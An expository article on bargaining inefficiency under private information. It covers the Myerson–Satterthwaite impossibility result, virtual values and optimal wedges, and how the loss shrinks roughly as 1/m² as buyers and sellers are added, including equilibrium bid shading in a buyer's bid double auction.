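# Vanishing bargaining inefficiency as the number of traders grows

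## Private information and the loss in a single bargain

Bargaining inefficiency is the value lost when two parties who could both gain from a trade do not make it. One source is private information. Each party knows what the object is worth to itself but can only guess its worth to the other, so each has a reason to hold out for a better price. Economists have known since the early 1980s that, under standard assumptions, no set of bargaining rules eliminates this loss when one buyer faces one seller. They learned a few years later that the loss shrinks very quickly as more buyers and sellers join the market. Both results belong to mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how well different rules work when participants have information they may prefer to hide.

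Gresik and Satterthwaite (1989), in *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency*, introduce the problem with a seller who values an object at $48 and a buyer who values it at $52. If both know both values, a mediator can propose a take-it-or-leave-it price of $50, and both accept. Now suppose that each knows only their own value. The buyer believes that the seller's value lies between $25 and $55, and may hold out for a price below $50. The seller believes that the buyer's value lies between $45 and $75, and may hold out for a price above $50. Holding out is reasonable, because a trader who gives way at once lets the other take an outsized share of any gain. But if both hold out, the object stays with the seller, who values it less, and a possible gain of $4 is lost.

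### The terms of the problem

A trader's reservation value is the price at which it is indifferent between trading one unit and not trading. It is $48 for this seller and $52 for this buyer. Traders have private values when each knows its own reservation value and would not revise it after learning the others' values. Values are roughly private for a piano that the buyer wants to play, but not for an oil field, because the seller's geological survey would change the buyer's estimate of what the field is worth. The gains from trade are the buyer's reservation value minus the seller's, summed over all completed trades. The price cancels out because the seller receives what the buyer pays. An outcome is ex post efficient if every trade that would produce a gain, given the actual values, takes place.

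A mechanism is any set of rules that turns the traders' actions into a decision about who trades and who pays what. Examples include haggling, posted prices and sealed bids. Each trader has a plan that specifies its action for every reservation value it might have. The plans form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if no trader can raise its expected gain by switching plans, given the others' plans and the probabilities of their values. Economists use this equilibrium to predict behaviour under a mechanism. A mechanism is incentive compatible if it is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium for every trader to report its true value.

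Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, consider only incentive compatible mechanisms, in which traders have no reason to lie about their values. Few real markets run on honest reports, but the restriction loses no generality. Given any equilibrium of any bargaining game, traders could instead report their values in confidence to a broker, who works out what each would have done in that equilibrium and carries out the result. If a trader could gain by lying to the broker, it could also have gained in the original game by playing as if its value were different, which contradicts equilibrium. By this argument, called the revelation principle, any limit on what incentive compatible mechanisms can achieve applies to every form of bargaining.

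Two further conditions express the idea of free exchange. Under voluntary participation, also called individual rationality, no trader expects to lose by taking part when it knows its own value but not the other's. A trader may still lose in some cases. Under budget balance, payments among the traders sum to zero, with no outside subsidy.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite studied one buyer and one seller, who owns a single indivisible object. Both are risk neutral, and each values a dollar the same whoever ends up with the object. Their reservation values are independent, and each has a continuous, positive probability density over some interval. If the interiors of the two intervals overlap, no mechanism that satisfies incentive compatibility, voluntary participation and budget balance is ex post efficient.

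A sealed-bid sale shows the temptation behind this result. The Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), a guide for general readers to that year's economics prize, gives the example of Erika selling a piano to Peter. Each names a price, and if Peter's is higher, they trade halfway between the two. Suppose Erika asks for slightly more than the piano is worth to her. She loses the sale only if Peter's bid is barely above her value, when she would have earned almost nothing from it. If the sale still goes through, she gets a better price. Her expected gain from a small exaggeration is roughly proportional to its size, and her expected loss is roughly proportional to its square, so a small enough exaggeration always raises her expected profit. Peter has the same reason to bid low.

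That explains why one trading rule fails. To rule out all of them, one can require efficiency and honest reporting and then calculate how much money this takes. Let v be the buyer's value and c the seller's. Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments, which three economists developed between 1961 and 1973, each participant pays the difference between the others' welfare without it and their welfare with it (Krishna and Perry, 1998, *Efficient Mechanism Design*). In a sale, the buyer deprives the seller of an object worth c, and so pays c. The seller provides the buyer with an object worth v, and so receives v. Each trader's report affects whether they trade but not the price that trader faces, so an honest trader trades exactly when the price suits it.

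Trade happens only when v is greater than c, so the mechanism always pays the seller more than it collects from the buyer. In the opening example, the buyer pays $48 and the seller receives $52, so someone else has to provide the other $4. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* uses the same example of a mechanism that subsidises trade and shows that the subsidy is unavoidable.

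Why can no cleverer payment scheme do it for less? Consider a buyer with value v who pretends to have a slightly lower value, v − ε. It then trades as often as the lower-value buyer does and makes the same expected payment, but it enjoys ε more each time it gets the object. To keep this buyer honest, the mechanism must leave it at least that much better off than the lower-value buyer. Adding up these small steps gives

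U(v) = U(v₀) + ∫ q(t) dt, with t running from v₀ to v,

where U is the buyer's expected gain, v₀ is the lowest value a buyer can have, and q(t) is the probability that a buyer of value t gets to trade. The integral is the buyer's information rent, the gain that a trader keeps because nobody else can observe its value. The seller has a matching rent, which is larger the lower its value.

Because the rent depends only on which trades take place, two mechanisms that trade in the same cases give each trader the same expected gain, apart from a constant. Voluntary participation limits how low that constant can be, because the most reluctant traders, the buyer with the lowest possible value and the seller with the highest, must not expect to lose. VCG payments give these two zero gain. Every other efficient mechanism must therefore give the traders at least as much as VCG does, and so must run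 a deficit at least as large. Loertscher and Marx (2021), in *Incomplete Information Bargaining with Applications to Mergers, Investment, and Vertical Integration*, show that the argument also works when the two intervals overlap only partly. The buyer then pays the larger of c and the lowest possible buyer value, and the seller receives the smaller of v and the highest possible seller value, which still produces a deficit on average.

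All the conditions matter. If the lowest buyer value is above the highest seller value, the traders can always trade at a fixed price between the two, so private information causes no loss. Efficient trade can also be possible when the distributions have gaps. Myerson and Satterthwaite give the case of a seller whose value is either 1 or 4 and a buyer whose value is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile trade, but it no longer does if every value in both intervals has positive density, however small. If participation need not be voluntary, an efficient mechanism can balance the budget, as d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had already shown. In their mechanism, each trader receives the expected benefit that its report brings to the others, who fund the payment among themselves. However, some traders, once they know their own values, expect to do worse than if they had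 stayed away. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, replace the assumption about money with the assumption that the object is a normal good, one that people want more of as they grow richer. Efficient trade is then possible if the traders' utility functions do not respond too strongly to their private information.

### Virtual values and the budget

Information rents also determine how much trade a mechanism can afford without a subsidy. Let F(v) be the probability that the buyer's value is below v, and f(v) the density at v. Suppose a mechanism trades a little more often with buyers of value v. It can collect up to v from each of them, but it must now leave a larger rent to every buyer with a higher value, and those buyers make up a share 1 − F(v) of the possibilities. Spread over the buyers of value v, the amount it can really collect is the buyer's virtual value:

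v − (1 − F(v)) / f(v).

For a seller, with F and f now describing the seller's own distribution, the virtual value is

c + F(c) / f(c).

This is the cost of obtaining the object from a seller of value c, including the rents of all lower-value sellers. A virtual value is a trader's reservation value adjusted for the information rent the trader must receive. The adjustment lowers buyers' values and raises sellers' values, so in some pairs who would gain from trading, the buyer's virtual value is below the seller's.

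Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that a trading rule can work without a subsidy if and only if it is monotone and the buyer's virtual value minus the seller's, averaged over the trades the rule produces, is at least zero. Monotone means that a higher buyer value never makes trade less likely and a higher seller value never makes it more likely. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that letting payments balance only on average does not raise the greatest achievable gain.

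### One buyer and one seller with uniform values

Suppose that both values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The buyer's value exceeds the seller's half of the time, and when it does, the average gap is 1/3. The expected ex post efficient gain is therefore 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.

The buyer's virtual value here is 2v − 1 and the seller's is 2c. Their difference, 2(v − c) − 1, averages at least zero among pairs who trade only if the average gap v − c among those pairs is at least 1/2. Under the efficient rule the average gap is only 1/3, so honest reporting with VCG payments needs an expected subsidy of 1/6, equal to the entire expected gain from efficient trade. The two are equal because VCG payments give each trader a payoff of v − c, so the subsidy has to cover the second trader's payoff.

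Without a subsidy, some trades have to go, and the cheapest ones to give up are those with the smallest gaps. Myerson and Satterthwaite maximised the expected gains subject to the budget test. Provided that virtual values rise with true values, the solution is to trade when

v − α(1 − F(v)) / f(v) > c + αF(c) / f(c),

with α the smallest number between 0 and 1 that passes the test. Setting α to 0 gives back the efficient rule. Setting it to 1 gives the rule that a profit-seeking broker would choose. With uniform values the inequality reduces to v − c > α/(1 + α), so the optimal mechanism simply imposes a wedge, a minimum excess of the buyer's value over the seller's.

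Elementary geometry gives its size. Each pair of values is a point in a unit square, and the pairs whose gap is at least w form a right triangle with two sides of length 1 − w. The probability of trade is the triangle's area, (1 − w)²/2, and the average gap inside it is w + (1 − w)/3. Setting that average equal to 1/2 gives w = 1/4, which corresponds to α = 1/3. Trade then happens with probability 9/32, and the expected gain is 9/32 × 1/2 = 9/64, or about 0.141, against an efficient gain of about 0.167. The relative inefficiency, meaning the share of the expected ex post efficient gains that a mechanism fails to realise, is 5/32, or 15.6%. Seven in every sixteen worthwhile trades do not happen, but the share of value lost is much smaller because these trades have the smallest gains.

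The split-the-difference sale that Erika and Peter use can achieve this optimum. Chatterjee and Samuelson had already analysed this sale, which is the simplest form of a double auction, in which buyers submit bids, sellers submit offers and one price clears the market. With uniform values, it has an equilibrium in which the seller asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 and the buyer bids 2v/3 + 1/12, so they trade exactly when v exceeds c by at least 1/4. If values ran uniformly from $0 to $100, a seller who valued the item at $48 would ask for $57 and a buyer who valued it at $52 would bid $43, so they would not trade. No equilibrium of any voluntary, unsubsidised bargaining game does better on average in this setting, though the auction also has worse equilibria.

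Other arrangements lose more. If the seller makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, the best price is halfway between c and 1, and a quarter of the efficient gain is lost. A profit-maximising broker who controls the only channel of trade allows a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/2, and half of the efficient gain is lost.

The 15.6% figure is specific to the uniform distribution. Liu and colleagues show that, for any independent distributions of non-negative values with a finite expected gain, the best unsubsidised mechanism secures at least half of the efficient gains, and that no higher guarantee is possible. Earlier work had placed the guaranteed share between 0.317 and 0.736. Their near-worst cases have probability masses at the lowest seller value and the highest buyer value. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*,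 shows that a simple fixed price can also secure at least half of the efficient gains whenever the seller's median value is below the buyer's.

In all these cases a trader shades its report because the report may move the price. In a very large market a single report has almost no effect on the price, so adding traders should shrink the loss, but we can't tell from this how fast. The speed also matters to people who model a single agent as a group of subagents with their own preferences and private information, because the agent's loss from internal bargaining may depend on how many subagents it has.

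## Why the unavoidable loss shrinks as buyers and sellers are added

When one buyer faces one seller, neither has another trading partner. In a larger market each trader has rivals, and a mechanism can use the rivals' reports to set that trader's terms. Gresik and Satterthwaite calculated the relative inefficiency of the best voluntary, unsubsidised mechanism for markets of different sizes. With uniform values, the loss falls from 15.6% for a single pair to 1.5% for four buyers and four sellers, and to less than 0.2% for twelve of each. Once the market has more than a few traders, doubling their number cuts the percentage lost to about a quarter of its previous size.

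The model has m buyers, who each want one unit of a good, and m sellers, who each own one. The proofs also cover unequal numbers if the ratio of buyers to sellers stays fixed as the market grows. Each buyer draws a reservation value from one distribution, and each seller draws one from another. The draws are independent, and both distributions have positive density over the same interval. Any buyer can trade with any seller. Everyone knows the distributions and the number of traders, but each trader's reservation value is private.

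### Ranking the traders

The market has 2m traders and m units. The gains from trade are largest when the units end up with the m traders who value them most, whether they started as buyers or sellers. Suppose two buyers have values of $90 and $55 and two sellers have values of $45 and $20. The two highest values belong to the buyers, so efficiency requires both sellers to sell. The gain is $145 − $65 = $80.

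The budget test for a single pair is almost the same with many traders. The rule must still be monotone, now on average over what the other traders might report. The total virtual value of the buyers who buy must also, on average, be at least that of the sellers who sell.

As with a single pair, the best rule applies only a share α of the virtual-value adjustment to compute each trader's score, and the m units go to the traders with the m highest scores. An α of 0 again gives the efficient outcome, and an α of 1 gives the profit-maximising broker's outcome. Gresik and Satterthwaite use α*, the smallest α that passes the budget test. They prove that α* exists for markets of every size, and that no voluntary, unsubsidised mechanism has larger expected gains than the rule with α*, as long as full virtual values never fall when true values rise.

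With uniform values, the adjustment is again a wedge. The rule subtracts α/(1 + α) from every buyer's value, leaves the sellers' values unchanged and ranks the results. For two buyers and two sellers, α* is 0.2256 and the wedge is 0.184, or $18.41 if values run from $0 to $100. The buyers in the example then have adjusted values of $71.59 and $36.59. The $90 buyer and the $45 seller now rank highest, so only one unit changes hands. The $90 buyer still gets the $20 seller's unit, for a gain of $70, but the $10 gain from a trade between the $55 buyer and the $45 seller is lost.

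### The subsidy that efficient trade requires

The size of the wedge depends on the deficit that efficient trade would run without it. This deficit can be calculated from VCG payments, because they are the cheapest way to get honest reports and an efficient outcome from willing traders. In the example, each buyer who gets a unit pays $45, because without that buyer the $45 seller would have kept a unit. Each seller who gives up a unit receives $55, because without that seller the $55 buyer would not have got one. With two trades, someone outside the market has to provide $20.

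Any single price between $45 and $55 would clear this market, since both buyers would want to buy and both sellers would want to sell. VCG payments charge buyers the lowest of these prices and pay sellers the highest. *When Walras meets Vickrey* (Delacrétaz, Loertscher and Mezzetti, 2022) proves that this holds whenever each trader buys or sells at most one unit of a uniform good. The deficit therefore equals the number of units traded times the price gap, which is the difference between the highest and lowest market-clearing prices. If traders can deal in several units, the deficit is at least that large.

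With more traders, more values fall in the same interval, so the values on either side of the clearing price lie closer together and the price gap narrows. But the mechanism also has to cover the gap on more trades.

Uniform values between 0 and 1 make both effects easy to calculate. The 2m values cut the interval into 2m + 1 pieces, each with an average length of 1/(2m + 1), and the price gap is one of these pieces. Buyers and sellers draw from the same distribution here, so each buyer has an even chance of being among the m highest values, and on average m/2 trades take place. Which values belong to buyers has no bearing on how far apart the values lie, so the two averages can be multiplied:

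expected subsidy = (m/2) × 1/(2m + 1) = m / (2(2m + 1)).

The total subsidy is 1/6 for a single pair, as in the earlier calculation, and 1/5 for two buyers and two sellers. It then rises towards a limit of 1/4. It hardly changes with the size of the market because the gap shrinks about as fast as the number of trades grows.

The gains from trade, in contrast, keep growing. The kth lowest of the 2m values averages k/(2m + 1). Adding up the m highest gives the expected value of the units after efficient trade, m(3m + 1)/(2(2m + 1)). Before trade the units were worth m/2 to their owners. The difference is the expected efficient gain:

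expected efficient gain = m² / (2(2m + 1)),

which is close to m/4 in a large market. Dividing the subsidy by the gain leaves exactly 1/m. Ten buyers and ten sellers therefore need a subsidy of only a tenth of their gain.

The total also settles at a positive level under other distributions. Loertscher and Mezzetti (2019), in *The deficit on each trade in a Vickrey double auction*, show that in a large market the deficit is at least the market-clearing price divided by the elasticity of excess supply at that price. The elasticity measures how strongly supply minus demand responds to the price. With uniform values the price is 1/2, and raising it by 1% increases supply by 1% and lowers demand by 1%. Excess supply therefore rises by 2% of the quantity traded, so the elasticity is 2 and the formula again gives 1/4.

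### The wedge that replaces the subsidy

Now suppose the mechanism subtracts a wedge w from every buyer's value before ranking the traders, and sets payments on the same principle as before. A buyer who trades pays the lowest price that would clear the adjusted market, plus w. A seller who trades receives the highest such price. The mechanism therefore gains w on each trade and loses the gap between the two clearing prices. It breaks even on average if the wedge is about as large as the average gap, which is 1/(2m + 1), or roughly 1/(2m). A wedge of 1/(2m) on m/2 trades raises 1/4, which is the deficit under efficient trade in a large market.

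In the example with the $18.41 wedge, the $90 buyer pays $55 and the $20 seller receives $45, which leaves a $10 surplus. With other values, the price gap is wider than the wedge and the mechanism pays out more than it collects. The surpluses and shortfalls cancel on average, and a designer can rearrange the payments so that they balance every time without changing who trades.

The wedge also determines the loss. In a large market with uniform values the clearing price is close to 1/2, and a wedge of w moves the buyers' cutoff up to about 1/2 + w/2 and the sellers' cutoff down to about 1/2 − w/2. The buyers who drop out are those with values between 1/2 and 1/2 + w/2, about mw/2 of them, and the same number of sellers drop out below 1/2. The missing trades would have produced gains of between 0 and w, or w/2 on average. The total loss is therefore about

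(mw/2) × (w/2) = mw²/4.

With w = 1/(2m), this is 1/(16m). Divided by an efficient gain of about m/4, it gives a relative inefficiency of about 1/(4m²).

The share of gains lost falls with the square of m because, as the market grows, lost trades become both a smaller share of worthwhile trades and less valuable. About m/2 trades would be worthwhile, and the wedge removes about 1/4 of a trade on average, whatever the size of the market, so the share of trades lost is about 1/(2m). A worthwhile trade produces an average gain of about 1/2, while a lost trade would have produced about 1/(4m), which is 1/(2m) times as much. Ten buyers and ten sellers therefore lose about 5% of their worthwhile trades and about 0.25% of their possible gains.

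Even a single pair partly fits this pattern, losing 7/32 of a trade on average, which is already close to 1/4. Adding traders hardly changes how many trades fail, but it does change which ones, because the values of the buyer and seller at the margin get closer together.

These estimates replace the price, the gap and the number of trades with their averages and ignore the small effect of the wedge on the gap. Gresik and Satterthwaite calculated α* numerically for markets of up to 24 traders. As a check, the table compares the two estimates with their wedge and relative inefficiency.

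| Buyers (and sellers), m | Efficient gain | Gain achieved | Wedge | Estimate 1/(2m + 1) | Relative inefficiency | Estimate 1/(4m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1667 | 0.1406 | 0.2500 | 0.3333 | 15.64% | 25.00% |
| 2 | 0.4000 | 0.3775 | 0.1841 | 0.2000 | 5.63% | 6.25% |
| 3 | 0.6429 | 0.6257 | 0.1382 | 0.1429 | 2.67% | 2.78% |
| 4 | 0.8889 | 0.8753 | 0.1091 | 0.1111 | 1.53% | 1.56% |
| 6 | 1.3846 | 1.3751 | 0.0764 | 0.0769 | 0.69% | 0.69% |
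| 8 | 1.8824 | 1.8750 | 0.0586 | 0.0588 | 0.39% | 0.39% |
| 10 | 2.3810 | 2.3750 | 0.0475 | 0.0476 | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 12 | 2.8800 | 2.8750 | 0.0399 | 0.0400 | 0.17% | 0.17% |

The estimate of the loss is poor for a single pair, where averages are a bad guide, but it is within about a tenth of the true figure for two buyers and two sellers and nearly exact from four of each. (The 15.64% for a single pair is a numerical result; the exact figure is 5/32, or 15.625%. Scanned copies of the 1989 article garble the gain achieved at m = 2 as 0.31146. The correct value is 0.37746, which Satterthwaite and Williams (1989), in *The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction*, reprint.)

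The absolute loss also falls, from 0.026 for one buyer and one seller to 0.005 for twelve of each, even though the larger market produces about twenty times the gain.

Suppose instead that the 24 traders split into twelve separate pairs. The pairs could gain a total of 12 × 1/6 = 2, and the best unsubsidised mechanism would secure 12 × 9/64, or about 1.69. In one market the traders could gain 2.88, because the buyers with the highest values can trade with the sellers with the lowest costs, and they would secure 2.875. Relative inefficiency understates the benefit of bringing traders together because it measures each arrangement against its own potential gain, which leaves out the rise in potential gain from 2 to 2.88.

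The loss vanishes only because α* falls as the market grows. A profit-maximising broker would keep α at 1 however many traders there were. With uniform values, that would keep the wedge at 1/2. In a large market the broker would then buy at about 1/4 and sell at about 3/4, and a quarter of the efficient gains would be lost.

### What holds for other distributions

1/(4m²) is an approximation for uniform values. Gresik and Satterthwaite prove an upper bound on the loss for every pair of distributions that meets their regularity conditions, which require smooth distributions and virtual values that never fall as true values rise. To state such bounds, economists call a quantity O(1/m) if, in large markets, it is at most some constant divided by m, and O(1/m²) if it is at most some constant divided by m².

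Their Theorem 4 shows that the loss disappears in the limit. For any positive α, however small, the corresponding mechanism needs no subsidy once the market is large enough. With α fixed, the lowest value at which buyers buy stays above the highest value at which sellers sell, and the gap does not shrink to zero. The mechanism collects this gap on every trade, so its revenue grows in proportion to the number of traders and eventually exceeds the cost of inducing honest reporting. The theorem also states that the shortfall under fully efficient trade tends to zero. This is true of the shortfall per trader but not of the total, which tends to 1/4 when values are uniform.

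Theorems 5 and 6 show that α* is at most O((ln m)^½/m) and relative inefficiency is at most O(ln m/m²), where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm makes little practical difference. When m is 1,000, ln m is about 7, while m² is a million.

Theorem 6 follows from Theorem 5 because the first trades lost are worth almost nothing. Raising α slightly above 0 prevents only trades between buyers and sellers whose values are nearly equal, so the expected gain barely changes. The gain has a slope of zero at α = 0, and for small α the loss is proportional to α² times the number of traders. The efficient gain is also proportional to the number of traders, so the relative inefficiency is proportional to α². Squaring the bound on α* therefore gives the bound on the relative inefficiency.

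The logarithm comes from a limitation of the proof. To bound α*, Gresik and Satterthwaite needed to know how far the average cutoff in a finite market lies from its large-market limit. Statisticians had already shown that this distance is of order 1/m for samples from a single distribution. But the adjusted values come from two distributions, one for buyers and one for sellers, and for this mixture Gresik and Satterthwaite could prove only a weaker bound, which includes the logarithm. They conjectured that the true rates were O(1/m) for α* and O(1/m²) for relative inefficiency, as their uniform example suggested.

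Later work on double auctions confirmed the conjecture indirectly. Satterthwaite and Williams showed that in one kind of double auction, the gap between the valuations of a buyer and a seller who should trade but don't is at most O(1/m), and noted that the optimal mechanism's gap must shrink at least as fast. Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams (1994) proved in *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* that relative inefficiency is O(1/m²) in any equilibrium of a broader class of double auctions. By the revelation principle, the best incentive compatible mechanism loses no more. Satterthwaite and Williams also show in *The Optimality of a Simple Market Mechanism* that no mechanism's worst-case loss vanishes faster than the double auction's.

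The loss shrinks at the same rate for all regular distributions, but its size depends on how dense values are near the market-clearing price. Suppose that buyers and sellers draw from the same distribution, with density f at that price. Values near the price are then about 1/(2mf) apart, and the wedge has to be about the same size. As with uniform values, the market loses about 1/4 of a trade. Each lost trade would have been worth about 1/(4mf), so the total loss is about 1/(16mf). If values are half as dense around the price, the loss doubles. Traders whose values are far from the price contribute to the gains but do little to narrow the wedge, so a large market can still have few traders close enough to the price to limit one another's bargaining power.

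### When more traders do not help

These results assume that traders keep drawing their values from the same distributions as the market grows, and that they can all trade with one another. Isolated pairs with uniform values lose 15.6% of their potential gains, however many pairs there are. Adding buyers who place no value on the good, or sellers who would never part with it, doesn't reduce the loss either.

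Bei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets*, study markets in which each trader may have its own distribution of values, some buyers may be unable to trade with some sellers, and there may be further limits, such as a cap on the number of trades. They prove that the best unsubsidised mechanism always secures at least half of the expected efficient gains. Earlier work had guaranteed a little under a third. Their proof starts from the efficient set of trades and drops some at random, in a way that favours buyers with high values and sellers with low ones. Dropping trades cannot violate the market's limits, and at least one rule of this kind passes the budget test while keeping half of the gains.

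No guarantee above one half is possible, because a single pair counts as a market of this kind, and Liu and colleagues showed that one half is the limit for single pairs. This is consistent with the 1/m² rate, because that rate describes a market that grows while its distributions stay fixed. The guarantee of one half has to hold for the least favourable distributions and restrictions at any market size.

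An outside subsidy reduces the loss in both settings, and the first part of the subsidy reduces it the most. In a large market with uniform values, a subsidy of 1/8 covers half of the shortfall. The wedge can then be half as wide, which removes three quarters of the loss, since the loss depends on the square of the wedge. Tatur (2005) proved a general version of this roughly quadratic relationship in *On the Trade off Between Deficit and Inefficiency and the Double Auction*. In the worst case, according to Bei and colleagues, a subsidy worth 1% of the efficient gains raises the guaranteed share from 50% to at least 56.6%, and a subsidy of 10% raises it to about 73.5%. Only a subsidy as large as the efficient gains can guarantee full efficiency in every market, whereas ten buyers and ten sellers with uniform values need only the 10% subsidy to reach it.

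### A benchmark for real markets

The optimal mechanism is hard to use in practice. Its scores depend on the distributions of buyers' and sellers' values, and α* depends on those distributions and the number of traders, so whoever runs the market would have to know all of this and rewrite the rules whenever any of it changed. Gresik and Satterthwaite found it hard even to imagine an institution that worked this way. They offered the mechanism as a benchmark and conjectured that a sealed-bid double auction, whose rules stay the same whatever the traders' values, could lose gains from trade of the same order.

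## How bidding changes in a double auction with more traders

Satterthwaite and Williams studied this conjecture using an auction whose rules depend only on the bids and offers. Each of the m buyers submits a sealed bid, and each of the m sellers submits a sealed offer. The auctioneer sorts all 2m bids and offers from lowest to highest and sets the price at the (m+1)th lowest. Buyers who bid at least the price buy, sellers who offered less than the price sell, and all trades take place at that price.

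Supply equals demand under this rule. Exactly m reports lie below the price. If t buyers bid at or above it, the other m − t buyers account for m − t of the reports below it, so the remaining t must come from sellers. (If several reports tie at the price, the auctioneer serves the highest bids first and draws lots among equal ones. In the equilibria discussed below, ties have zero probability.)

Any price between the mth and the (m+1)th lowest report would clear the market, and this auction picks the top of that range. With one buyer and one seller, the top of the range is the buyer's bid whenever they trade, so Satterthwaite and Williams call the mechanism the buyer's bid double auction. It is a simple model of a call market, which collects orders until an announced time and then executes them at a single price. Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis (2015) point out in *Price Discovery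 Using a Double Auction* that most stock and futures markets open their trading sessions this way.

### Why sellers report honestly and buyers bid low

A seller in this auction sells only if its offer is strictly below the price, so whenever it sells, another trader's report has set the price. A seller who offers less than the mth lowest of the other 2m − 1 reports sells at that amount, and a seller who offers more keeps its unit. As under VCG payments, the offer only determines whether the seller accepts a price that it cannot change. Honest reporting is therefore a dominant strategy: it is at least as good as any alternative, whatever the other traders do.

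Sellers receive the highest market-clearing price, as they would under VCG. Unlike VCG, this auction charges buyers the same price, so it never needs a subsidy, but buyers no longer have an incentive to bid their true values.

Let x be the mth lowest and y the (m+1)th lowest of the other 2m − 1 reports. A buyer who bids less than x gets nothing, and one who bids more than y gets a unit and pays y. A buyer who bids between x and y gets a unit and pays its own bid, because that bid is now the (m+1)th lowest report. Bidding its true value in this last case would earn the buyer nothing, so it is tempted to bid lower. A lower bid earns a profit if it stays above x, but if it falls below x, the buyer misses a worthwhile trade.

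The best bid balances the two. Suppose a buyer with value v raises its bid from b by a small amount δ. Let g(b) be the probability density of x at b. With probability of about g(b)δ, the increase carries the bid past x and wins a unit worth v − b more than its price. Let M(b) be the probability that b already lies between x and y. In that case the buyer would have won anyway, and the increase only makes it pay δ more. At the best bid the expected benefit equals the expected cost:

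(v − b) g(b) = M(b).

### How far buyers shade their bids

A buyer therefore shades its bid by v − b = M(b)/g(b). Satterthwaite and Williams work this out for a simplified case in which buyers' and sellers' values have the same distribution F, with density f, and one buyer believes everyone else reports honestly.

M(b) is then the probability that exactly m of the other 2m − 1 values are below b. When this happens, each of those m values is an independent draw from the part of the distribution below b, which has density f(b)/F(b) at its upper end. Any of the m could be the highest, so the highest has density m f(b)/F(b) there. The highest of the m values below b is x, so g(b) equals M(b) times m f(b)/F(b). Substituting this into the condition for the best bid cancels M(b) and leaves

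v − b = F(b) / (m f(b)).

Shading falls in proportion to 1/m because, with more traders, a buyer who shades is less likely to get a better price and more likely to lose the trade. If the other traders' values are uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that a bid of 0.5 sets the price is 50% with one buyer and one seller, 18% with ten of each and 6% with a hundred of each. Reports near the price are also closer together in larger markets, so a slightly higher bid is more likely to overtake one. The probability that raising the bid by 0.01 wins a unit rises from about 1% to 3.5% and then 11% across the same three markets.

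With uniform values the formula becomes v − b = b/m, so the best bid is

b = m v / (m + 1).

In equilibrium the other buyers shade their bids too, but with uniform values this does not change a buyer's best bid. If the others all bid the same fraction of their values, their bids are still spread evenly upwards from zero. Each report below b is still equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and b, so the same calculation applies. It is therefore an equilibrium for sellers to report their values honestly and for every buyer to bid m/(m+1) of its value. With one buyer and one seller, the buyer bids half its value, which is also its best take-it-or-leave-it offer to a seller with a uniform value. The fraction rises to two thirds with two buyers and two sellers, and to ten elevenths with ten of each.

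Most other distributions give no such simple formula, because a buyer's best bid depends on how the other buyers shade theirs. Satterthwaite and Williams deal with this by separating the two ways in which a higher bid can win a unit. It can overtake a seller's offer or another buyer's bid:

[m f₁(b) K + (m − 1) h(b) L] (v − b) = M.

Here f₁ is the density of sellers' values, and h is the density of the other buyers' bids. K is the probability that a seller's offer at b is the one the buyer has to beat, and L is the same probability for a rival buyer's bid at b. Nobody knows h without already knowing the equilibrium, but a density can't be negative. Leaving out the second term in the brackets therefore gives an upper limit on shading:

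v − b ≤ M / (m f₁(b) K).

M and K are probabilities of almost the same event, in samples that differ by one seller, so their ratio stays bounded as the market grows. That leaves 1/m. The result is their Theorem 5.3. For every m of at least 2, and every equilibrium in which sellers are honest and buyers share a bidding strategy B,

v − B(v) ≤ κ(v) / m

for every value v strictly between 0 and 1. The function κ depends on the distributions but not on m, and it is the same for every equilibrium.

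The bound is loose. With uniform values, κ(v) = v(2 − v)/(1 − v), so a buyer with a value of 0.5 could shade by up to 1.5/m, more than three times the shading in the equilibrium above. As v approaches 1, the bound grows without limit, while actual shading never exceeds 1/(m + 1). The 1/m rate cannot be improved, however, because shading in the uniform example falls as 1/m. Roberts and Postlewaite had shown in 1976 that the most a trader can gain by misreporting goes to zero as the economy grows, but they gave no rate and did not describe equilibrium behaviour.

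### An auction with six traders

Suppose three buyers have values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three sellers have values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Efficiency requires two trades, in which the buyers with values of 0.9 and 0.6 buy from the sellers with values of 0.2 and 0.5. If everyone reported their true value, the fourth-lowest report would be 0.6, and both trades would take place at that price.

In the equilibrium for uniform values, each buyer bids three quarters of its value. The bids and offers, from lowest to highest, are then 0.2, 0.225, 0.45, 0.5, 0.675 and 0.8, and the price is 0.5. Only the buyer with value 0.9 has bid at least the price, and only the seller who offered 0.2 is below it.

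| Trader | Value | Report in equilibrium | Gain if all were honest | Gain in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 0.9 | 0.675 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Buyer | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Buyer | 0.3 | 0.225 | 0 | 0 |
| Seller | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Seller | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Seller | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The trade worth 0.7 still happens, but the one worth 0.1 is lost. The 0.9 buyer shades its bid the most, by 0.225, and still trades, because shading can only prevent a trade if the buyer's value is close to the price. The lower price moves 0.1 of surplus from the 0.2 seller to the 0.9 buyer but does not change the total.

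The 0.6 buyer could have won a unit at a profit with any bid between 0.5 and 0.6, but it had to choose its bid without knowing the other reports.

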